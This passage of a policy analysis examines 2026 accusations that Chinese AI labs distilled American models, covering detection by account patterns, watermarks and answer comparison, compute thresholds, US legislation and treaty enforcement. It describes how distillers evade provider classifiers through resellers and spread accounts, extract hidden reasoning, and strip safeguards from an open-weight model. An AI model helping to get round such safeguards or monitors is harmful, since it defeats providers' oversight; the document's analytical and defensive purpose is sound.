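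Alibaba had not answered the Global Times's request for comment when the Chinese newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who attributed the allegations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and called distillation a widely used way to compress models. Tian is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in itself. The dispute is over covert collection and what the companies did with the outputs.

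A general denial from the accused companies leaves the thousands of coordinated accounts unexplained, but the companies can't properly contest the evidence while the accusers keep the logs private. An independent auditor could compare the teacher model's logs with the student model's training files, but only if both sides cooperated or a regulator compelled them to.

The table separates what accusers have said from what outsiders can verify.

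| Accusation | Collection | Use in training | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI against DeepSeek | Accounts and code described | Inferred from the code's purpose | No public measurement |
| Anthropic against MiniMax, February | Accounts and traffic described in detail | Inferred from timing and volume | No public measurement |
| Anthropic against Alibaba, September | Accounts and traffic described in detail | Asserted for three named models | No public measurement |
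| Anthropic against SenseTime | Purchase from vendors described | Software and training runs described | No public measurement |
| US agencies against Moonshot over Kimi K3 | Asserted | Asserted | Disputed by outside researchers |
| OpenAI against Moonshot | Asserted without hard evidence | Unproven | No public measurement |

### Accounts, payments and traffic

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, which one busy programmer could produce. A provider therefore has to look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic's February disclosure says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. The joint advisory suggests watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and for accounts that use far more than expected for their subscriptions.

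The content of the requests helps too. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is harmless, but when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, someone is probably building a training set. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such patterns, including requests meant to draw out the model's hidden reasoning.

Distillers reduce these signals by spreading requests across accounts, companies and cloud services, often through resellers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. No single provider sees all of that traffic, so the agencies want providers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they find. SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise this sharing among competitors or what legal protection they would have.

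#### False alarms

A large business customer can look much like a distiller. It may open many accounts at once, run them at full capacity and send thousands of requests built from one template. A research group comparing models on a standard test does much the same. SecureWorld warns that rules based on behaviour can flag legitimate users and miss distillers.

Anthropic has published one relevant error rate. In October, it said that its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to EconoTimes. Even a rate that low can produce mostly false alarms if distillation is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of distillation requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

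- If 1 request in 100 comes from a distiller, about 90% of the flagged requests are genuine.
- If 1 request in 10,000 does, only about 8% are.

Looking for groups of related accounts reduces this problem, because unrelated customers seldom share payment details and timing. But the published figure concerns blocked requests, and Anthropic gives no error rate for identifying the company behind a campaign, which is the finding that matters most in a dispute. A regulator should ask how many attributions the provider has tested against known cases, and how many were wrong.

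Anthropic also reported that its safeguards reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. A 99% reduction from 16 million exchanges would still leave 160,000, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

The agencies recommend secretly giving worse answers to accounts suspected of distillation. This makes the collected data less useful without alerting the distiller, who might then move elsewhere. It would also harm any legitimate customer the provider had misidentified, and that customer would not know there was anything to appeal. A permit could allow the practice only if the provider records each case and has someone review it promptly.

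### Traces in the student

Account evidence stops where the collector's own computers begin. To show use, an investigator can look for signs of the teacher in the student.

#### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds as its model writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at every step, and the model slightly favours the group labelled green. About half the tokens in ordinary text are green, while watermarked text contains more. Another model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up some of the same preference.

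The investigator then has the student write a long text and counts its green tokens. With g for the green share and T for the number of tokens:

z = (g − 0.5) × 2 × √T

The result, z, is how many standard deviations the count lies above the count expected by chance. If 51% of 100,000 tokens are green, z is about 6.3, and chance would produce a result that high less than once in a billion tests. With only 1,000 tokens, the same 51% gives a z of 0.6, which is not evidence of training. The formula treats tokens as independent, so the investigator has to remove repeated phrases first.

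A watermark trace that is unlikely to be chance may still have an innocent source. People post AI answers on websites, in forums and in shared code, so a developer who trains on recent web pages will pick up some watermarked text without meaning to. The provider could use a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects. A trace of that key would be much harder to explain by ordinary web data, though if a suspected account belongs to a reseller, some of its customers might also publish their answers.

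A watermark can help only if the provider added it before the collection began. The trace it leaves in the student model weakens if the developer rewrites or translates the text, or mixes it with a lot of other data. Neither of Anthropic's two disclosures reports finding a watermark in a student model.

#### Comparing the models' answers

If there is no watermark, the investigator can check whether the student resembles the alleged teacher more closely than it resembles other models. Shared mistakes and unusual phrasing are more informative than correct answers, which are poor evidence because good models agree on them.

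Suppose the student and the teacher both get the same 200 multiple-choice questions wrong, and unrelated models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option 40% of the time. If the student and the teacher were unrelated, the investigator would expect about 80 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7. If there are 110, that is more than four standard deviations above the expected number, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

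Two models can share an error even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Both may have learned it from the same textbook or from a third model, or their developers may have bought data from the same vendor. A model giving its name as Claude is even weaker evidence, since the web contains many conversations in which Claude introduces itself.

An investigator who tests many pairs of models will also find matches by chance. Comparing 20 students with five possible teachers takes 100 tests, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will produce about one false match even if none of the students was trained on a teacher's outputs. The investigator should name the suspected teacher before testing and use models that could not have learned from it as controls. Earlier versions of the student are especially useful, because the accusation is stronger if the resemblance appears only in versions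 trained after the outputs were allegedly collected.

The forwarding that Anthropic describes could also mislead an investigator. Someone who tested Moonshot's service while it was passing requests to Claude would have found a very close resemblance between Kimi and Claude, because the answers came from Claude. Investigators should therefore run the student's parameters directly on a trusted computer whenever possible.

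A hidden trait, like the owl preference in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, could also mark a model as trained on another's outputs. Such traits seldom pass between models built on different base models, so this would work better for checking a company's own successor models than for catching a foreign rival.

#### Training files

A regulator with access to the student's training files can check more directly, by taking a random sample of the files and searching the teacher's logs for the same passages. Exact matches of long, distinctive passages are strong evidence that the teacher generated them. As with inference logs, a sample of a few hundred records is usually enough to find material that makes up 1% of the total.

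The permit could require whoever holds the teacher model to keep fingerprints of its outputs (short codes computed from the text) after deleting the text. It could also require anyone training a student model under the permit to keep a dated list of data sources. The fingerprints would not match heavily rewritten text, and a dishonest developer could withhold some files. But a false list would still be a specific claim that the regulator could disprove or an employee could report.

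### Measuring how much the student gained

Public evidence of distillation's effect is much thinner than the accusations imply. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the accused labs collected. This makes a large effect plausible, but the experiments did not measure what Qwen or Kimi gained.

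In the same research, Anthropic found that distillation from a frontier model can help a student model reach dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. A regulator therefore can't establish that a student is safe just by searching its training data for dangerous topics.

*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. That suggests an experienced developer expected distillation to speed up progress. Comparing ByteDance with its competitors can't show by how much, because they also differ in money, staff and chips.

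For a single student, a controlled experiment would give a far better answer:

effect of the outputs = score after training with them − score after training without them

The investigator should replace the missing outputs with the best data the developer could lawfully have used. Otherwise, the experiment measures the value of having training data at all. A developer can always use R1's worked solutions, because R1's licence is permissive.

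The retraining need not cost much. Training on the February total of 16 million exchanges, at the length and student size assumed below, takes about 3,200 chip-hours on H100s running at half of peak speed. At $3 per chip-hour, each version costs around $10,000. The base model and the original data would be harder to obtain, but a permit authority could require access to both for its inspectors as a condition of approval.

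### Why compute monitoring can miss distillation

Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges contains 2,000 tokens and a developer trains a student with 30 billion active parameters on all of them once:

tokens = 1.6 × 10^7 × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10^10

training compute = 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 3.2 × 10^10 ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP

That is below the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for training. Their draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, and at half of peak speed those chips could finish the run in eight or nine days if the model fits in their memory. Compute monitoring alone could therefore miss a training run that used all the outputs Anthropic counted in February.

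It would be less likely to miss a campaign on the scale reported for Alibaba. The result is sensitive to how much of the data the developer keeps:

| Training data, at 2,000 tokens an exchange | Training compute, FLOP | Above 10^22? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February | 5 × 10^19 | No |
| All 16 million exchanges in February | 6 × 10^21 | No |
| 28 million exchanges | 1 × 10^22 | At the threshold |
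| Alibaba's 151 million exchanges | 5.4 × 10^22 | Yes |
| The best tenth of Alibaba's exchanges | 5.4 × 10^21 | No |

Training on longer exchanges would take more compute. An agent's conversation can easily run to 20,000 tokens, and at that length, training on the February total would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on the same data several times would also raise this figure, while using a smaller student model would lower it.

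These figures cover only the training on Claude's outputs. If the student had already been trained on 10 trillion tokens of other text, that training would have taken 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far above the threshold. A rule that counts both stages would bring the student to a regulator's attention because of its total training compute. But compute measurements are the same whether the text came from Claude, a library or the developer's own staff, so inspectors who want to know the source have to ask for the training files.

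## Enforcing the rule on outputs in law and across borders

If the evidence shows that a developer trained a student model on the permitted model's outputs without approval, the remedy depends mostly on who the developer is. An authority can punish its own permit holder, and a provider can sue a customer who accepted its terms. If the developer is a foreign company that neither holds a permit nor accepted the terms, sanctions may be a government's only remedy.

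| Instrument | What someone has to prove | Whom it works against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Nothing in court | Anyone using the provider's service | Distillers open new accounts and keep what they collected |
| Suing for breach of contract | An agreement, a breach and a loss | Customers with assets within a court's reach | People who never accepted the terms |
| Copyright | Ownership of protected text, and copying | Almost nobody, for unedited outputs | The text has no human author |
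| Trade-secret law | A secret, efforts to protect it, and improper means | Collectors of hidden reasoning | Providers sell ordinary answers to the public |
| Computer-misuse law | Access without permission | People who get around bans and blocks | Suspects abroad |
| Sanctions | Whatever the government's own procedure requires | Foreign companies that need its goods, banks or customers | Companies that can manage without them |
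| Loss of a permit | Breach of a condition | Permit holders | Developers who have no permit |

### Closing accounts and suing customers

A provider can close an account within minutes on suspicion alone, but a reseller with thousands of accounts can replace it the same day. A permit should require the holder to save the relevant logs before closing an account, because the closure warns the distiller and the logs may be the only evidence.

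To win a contract case, the provider must show that the customer accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. The loss is hard to measure. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 contained an estimated 32 billion tokens, worth $480,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million, and the distiller may have paid for them. The provider could claim a share of the student model's earnings, but it would then have to show how much of the student's ability came from the teacher. None of the public accusations includes that measurement.

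The holder's contracts could set a fixed payment for each breach, though courts often refuse to enforce a sum far above any plausible loss. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a developer who buys saved conversations from a data vendor has made no promise to the teacher's owner.

### The doubts of Henderson and Lemley

The American legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley question whether such terms bind even the customers who accept them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they observed that model developers had enforced their terms only by suspending accounts, and that none had yet gone to court for damages or an injunction.

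A licence normally permits something that the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a book. Henderson and Lemley argue that model outputs mostly have no copyright, because no human wrote them, so there may be nothing to license. A provider can argue that its terms are an ordinary contract and don't depend on copyright. But US copyright law overrides state-law claims that would create a right equivalent to copyright, and Henderson and Lemley think courts may treat a ban on reusing uncopyrighted text as such a claim. They expect bans on building competing models to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful use, because bans on competing models also restrict competition.

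Courts have ruled both ways on similar contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. The court reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the parties to it. But in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against a company that copied and sold public posts. X's users owned the posts, and the judge thought X was trying to run a private copyright system. AI companies are in a similar position to X if they assign their rights in outputs to the user, as OpenAI does.

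A later ruling strengthens the first step of the argument. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. No court is known to have decided whether a provider can enforce a ban on training competing models.

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that large distillation campaigns involve more than reuse of text. In 2022, a California court found that hiQ Labs, which scraped LinkedIn profiles, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors used false profiles. A claim about false identities doesn't look much like a copyright claim. So a provider probably has a reasonable case against a business that signed an agreement and lied about who was using the account. It has a much weaker case against an honest customer who trained a small model on answers they had bought.

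Henderson and Lemley argue that the terms discourage good-faith research and competition, and that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid. With a permit condition, legislators would make that decision for training on outputs. The duty would come from a public authority, so it would not depend on whether a court upholds the company's terms.

### Copyright, trade secrets and computer misuse

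To bring a copyright claim, the provider must own the text. Some outputs contain enough human writing to qualify for copyright, but the human is then usually the owner. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court similarly recognised copyright in an AI-generated image and gave it to the user who had written the prompts. AI companies may also be reluctant to argue that training on someone else's text infringes copyright. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that writers, artists and media companies are making that argument in lawsuits against them.

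Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The US statute allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. An answer that any subscriber can get for a few cents is unlikely to qualify as a secret. A model's hidden reasoning is more likely to, since providers deliberately withhold it.

The scale of collection may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. US courts can sometimes award damages for foreign sales too. In 2024, another appeals court let Motorola recover for the Chinese company Hytera's sales outside the US because part of the misconduct had happened in the country. But a provider still has to connect the outputs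 to the rival's product, and *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, identifies that proof as the main obstacle to trade-secret claims over distillation.

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person who is allowed to open a file does not break this law by opening it for a bad reason. A paying customer who trains a student model on outputs against the provider's terms therefore probably commits no offence under the act. Someone who keeps returning under false names after the provider has banned and blocked them runs a greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a violation where a company kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address.

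Prosecutors also need a defendant they can bring to court, and the staff of a laboratory in Beijing are unlikely to appear. Maldonado thinks neither the computer-misuse act nor trade-secret law would be effective against coordinated, state-backed extraction.

### The US response in 2026

The White House and Congress have therefore looked for ways to penalise foreign developers without suing them.

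| Measure | What it does | Stage on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Commits the administration to share information and consider penalties | Issued 23 April |
| H.R. 8283 | Would create a public list, a vote on trade restrictions and optional sanctions | Approved by a House committee; not known to have passed the House |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Would have NIST write voluntary guidance | Announced 22 October |
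| Commerce rule on remote access to chips | Blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced US chips remotely | Issued 16 November |

#### The White House memorandum

In the memorandum NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum committed the administration to tell US companies what it knew about the attackers and their methods, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

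The memorandum imposes no penalties. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also faults the memorandum for naming no legal powers and ignoring the connection with chips. A distiller needs chips to train the student model and run it afterwards, and can rent them in a third country. The Commerce rule of 16 November, announced in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), deals with renting. It applies to Chinese AI companies and other restricted entities whether or not they distil models, so a company that gives up distillation is still covered.

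#### What H.R. 8283 would do

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is much more specific. Its definition of an extraction attack covers breaches of a provider's terms as well as fraud and evasion of controls. A distiller won't announce its purpose, so the House bill would let officials infer it from the volume, pattern and timing of the requests, their concentration on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, and any match with another model's development schedule. These are close to the signs Anthropic relied on in its February accusations.

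The bill sets a timetable that runs from the day it becomes law:

- Within 180 days, officials assess which foreign entities have carried out attacks or supplied the fraudulent accounts.
- Within 210 days, they report to Congress, publish guidance on defence, and vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.
- For the next three years, they update the report annually.

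Officials would also publish a list of attackers. The president could freeze offenders' property and block their transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because it lets the president offer to postpone sanctions if a company stops its attacks.

CBO's official cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), puts the spending needed at $35 million up to 2031. The programme is cheap compared with the far higher cost of developing the models it is meant to protect.

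The bill's drafting leaves odd gaps in which attacks it covers. Read literally, the Entity List vote covers only attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete, so it would miss every campaign reported in 2026. The public list covers attacks "in the past year". If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and officials took the full 180 days, campaigns that ended before the summer of 2026 would be too old to list. The optional sanctions cover older attacks.

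The bill would also protect only closed, American-owned models, and only against foreigners. It would not apply to an American company that distilled a domestic rival's model, so even if Congress passes it, it can't replace a permit rule on training on model outputs.

#### Did the House pass it?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to IAPS, after changing the text to put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. The CBO's 28 May estimate still describes the committee's version. The Chinese outlet Huxiu reported on 10 July that the House had passed the bill, but that is probably a mistake. Its article gives the same three dangers of distillation as Maldonado, who reports only a unanimous committee vote, so someone may have mistaken that vote for one by the whole House.

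In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, also submitted its text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The committee then allowed the House to consider only the amendments on an approved list. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a record of the floor amendments, lists one under Huizenga's name, which concerns transfers of missile technology to Australia and the UK.

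The House passed the defence bill in July (Speaker of the House, *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). By mid-October the Senate's version had cleared only its committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Negotiators could still add the model theft text to a final version.

In a student magazine article dated 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) still urged the government to pass the act. The article is weak evidence of the bill's status, but it is consistent with the official documents, none of which records a vote by the full House on H.R. 8283. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse.

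#### The NIST bill

The milder AI Cyber Defense Act, sponsored by the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST's director could name further individuals and organisations of concern. According to Johnson, the agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing around open models.

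That definition could be the most useful part of the bill. The bill would not punish distillers, but a permit authority or a court could use a careful public definition. The bill was announced in October and faces the same January deadline as H.R. 8283.

#### Could the bill catch legitimate research?

Maldonado's objection that H.R. 8283 relies too heavily on companies' terms of service is especially strong for researchers abroad. The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" covers Chinese and Russian organisations and any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. Suppose a university group in Toronto trains a small student model on a closed American model's answers, against the provider's terms, and publishes a paper. The bill's wording would make that group an entity of concern that could appear on the attackers list, while a Boston group that ran the same experiment could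 not be listed.

Officials would be unlikely to sanction the Toronto group, but its lawyers could not promise that, and some researchers would drop the project. Comparing several models also involves structured, high-volume requests, one of the signs from which officials may infer a bad purpose. The bill exempts training that the model's owner has authorised, but to use this exemption the researchers would need permission from a company whose product they may be criticising.

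Besides safe harbours for researchers, Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. Much of that evidence would come from AI companies, including competitors of the accused, and a wrongly listed organisation can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen. Without a summary, the list would have the same weakness as the companies' own accusations. A summary need not expose intelligence sources.

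### China's response

Chinese officials have publicly rejected the accusations and called the US claims legally unsound. The legal objection has some basis, since no court has ruled on the conduct and the US bill that would define it isn't law.

China could also retaliate under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. The law forbids people and organisations from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue in Chinese courts. If the US government froze Moonshot's assets, an international bank might have to choose between breaking American law and facing a lawsuit in China.

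Dependence on Chinese models is another source of pressure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, describes a Chinese state policy of building an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. It also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Both committees want a tougher policy, so their account of Chinese motives deserves some caution. Still, companies that depend on these models would be in difficulty if Washington or Beijing cut off their access.

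Some Chinese commentary is less dismissive. Huxiu treats distillation as a normal technique and says the main difficulty is separating lawful research from unauthorised extraction. This is close to Maldonado's position and suggests that a narrow rule against fraud and covert collection would be easier to negotiate than a rule against distillation in general.

### Taking away a permit

A permit authority has an easier task than any of these governments when the offender is its own permit holder. It needs to show only that the holder trained a student model without approval, without having to establish a loss, find an owner for the outputs or prove that anyone used a false name. The permit can also make it a breach to refuse to hand over the training files, so that a holder gains nothing by hiding them.

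The penalty has to allow for the breaches that go undetected. As a rough guide:

smallest effective penalty = gain from the breach / chance of being penalised

If unapproved training saves a developer $50 million and one offender in ten is caught, a fine below $500 million leaves the average offender better off. Few fines are that large, but suspending a permitted model that earns $200 million a month would cost its developer $600 million over three months.

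Suspension also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, such as a hospital that relies on the model, so a regulator with no other sanction will hesitate to act. The authority should have milder sanctions too. It could first order the holder to stop using the student model, then forbid it to train further models, then bar it from taking new customers, and withdraw the permit only if the breaches continue. The holder should be able to appeal, but a student model that failed its safety tests should stay offline until the appeal is decided.

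Deleting the student model is often the fairest remedy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models that the company had developed with users' photos without proper consent. Such an order works on a closed model whose copies the authority can find, but it has no force against a foreign rival with no permit.

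### What an international permit would add

Under an agreement between states, each government would enforce the rule against developers in its own territory, which would help only if governments punished their own companies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes two ways a treaty might deal with violations. Members could impose sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, as with other treaties, or they could jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and withhold them from a member that cheated. Nobody has built the key system, so Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

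#### A duty without a contract

Domestic law in each member state should bind the student's developer directly. The treaty might provide:

> Each party shall forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to train a model on outputs that they know, or have good reason to believe, came from a permitted model, unless the responsible authorities have approved the training. The prohibition applies whether or not they have agreed to the permit holder's terms, and buying the outputs from someone else is not a defence.

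This would cover developers who buy conversations from a vendor, and it avoids the doubts about terms of service. It needs the same exemptions as the sample clause for research, narrow classifiers and public text. The parties would also have to decide whose approval counts. Letting the student model's home country decide alone would invite favouritism, and giving the teacher model's country a veto would let it protect its own companies. It would be better for the student model's home authority to decide after a joint test, with an independent panel to settle disagreements.

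#### Shared records of breaches

A distiller banned by one provider can move to another, partly because the providers don't tell each other enough. Just Security cites reporting that members of the Frontier Model Forum limit what they share about distillation because they are unsure what competition law allows. US authorities said in 2014 that sharing information about cyberattacks need not break that law, and Congress legally protected such sharing in 2015. Governments could do the same for distillation, as long as the companies shared account and attack data and not prices or plans.

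An international register could then hold payment details, network addresses and fingerprints of stolen outputs. Each entry should state whether the breach is suspected, admitted or proved, and suspicions should expire unless someone confirms them. The accused company should be able to reply. Governments will rarely share intelligence, so proof should come from logs and training files that a neutral inspector has examined.

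#### Mutual recognition of penalties

Unless countries recognize each other's decisions to revoke permits, a developer that loses its permit in one country can keep operating in another. Development banks dealt with a similar problem in a 2010 agreement. When the World Bank bars a company for more than a year for fraud, four other development banks normally bar it too. The agreement covers only public decisions and lets a bank opt out in a particular case.

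AI authorities could adopt the same structure, recognising only published decisions that the developer had been able to appeal. Governments will accept this more readily for fraud than for technical breaches. Without the opt-out, a state that suspected another of using the rule to favour its own companies might leave the agreement.

#### Terms for non-members

Finke considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China, with some weaker AI powers outside it. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, which gave them a reason to join. An AI agreement could similarly bar members from selling model access, cloud computing or advanced chips to developers in countries without an equivalent rule. A developer in such a country could still buy them if it accepted inspections itself, so that a careful company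 wouldn't lose access because a small country had failed to act.

Members also need a way to withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. This is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements, but very long for distillation. By the earlier estimate, 16 H100s could train a student model on all 16 million of the February exchanges in eight or nine days. A state could give notice and let its companies collect outputs for months before the duty lapsed. The treaty should keep the duty in force for anything collected during membership, and let other members restrict access as soon as they receive notice.

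China's participation would matter more than any of this wording. All six companies named in the US agencies' September advisory are Chinese. If China stayed out, the duty would not bind those companies, and the other members could use only access controls and sanctions. If it joined, the agreement would depend on Chinese authorities investigating some of their country's leading AI companies.

### Students that nobody can recall

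Enforcement becomes much harder once a developer has published the student model's parameters. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that the White House alleged was built with Claude's outputs, is open-weight. Even if an investigation proved the allegation and Moonshot paid a fine and deleted its own copy, everyone who had downloaded the model would still have theirs.

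Sanctions on the developer don't solve this. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released a new open-weight model in 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST judged the model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model so far, and a user could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The listing may have slowed Zhipu by making chips harder to get, but it did not stop the release.

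An authority can still act against the places where most people get models. It could order large cloud companies and model libraries in member states to stop hosting a student model that fails its safety tests. A fingerprint of the published file would identify exact copies, but any further training changes the parameters and therefore the fingerprint. Users can also rename a model and build it into other products, so the committee considers such models much harder to trace than banned telecoms equipment.

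A hosting ban would also disrupt companies that adopted the model in good faith. The committee investigated the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and found that replacing a model can take months. Just Security recommends transition periods and licences for existing users if the US sanctions the developers. IAPS would start with a narrower measure, barring federal agencies from using models made by entities that carry out extraction attacks, with exceptions for security and research. That would protect the government's own systems without disrupting private users, but the model would remain available.

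Other developers can also train new models on the released student without ever using the original teacher. Just Security describes this spread between Chinese laboratories as something that controls on named companies can't easily reach. The treaty duty could extend to anyone who knowingly trains on an unapproved student. But knowledge would be hard to prove after two or three generations of models, and if liability continued through every generation, it would eventually cover most of the industry. A reasonable limit would be to cover only students on the public register, from the date they are listed.

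Acting quickly therefore matters more than the size of the penalty. H.R. 8283 would give officials 180 days for their first assessment, while a developer could collect outputs, train a student model and publish it within a few weeks. A permit should let the authority order an immediate stop to collection on reasonable suspicion, with a hearing within days. It should also forbid publication of a student's parameters until the tests are complete. If a developer is outside the permit system, the best chance of preventing the release is to cut off its access to outputs before it has enough to train on.
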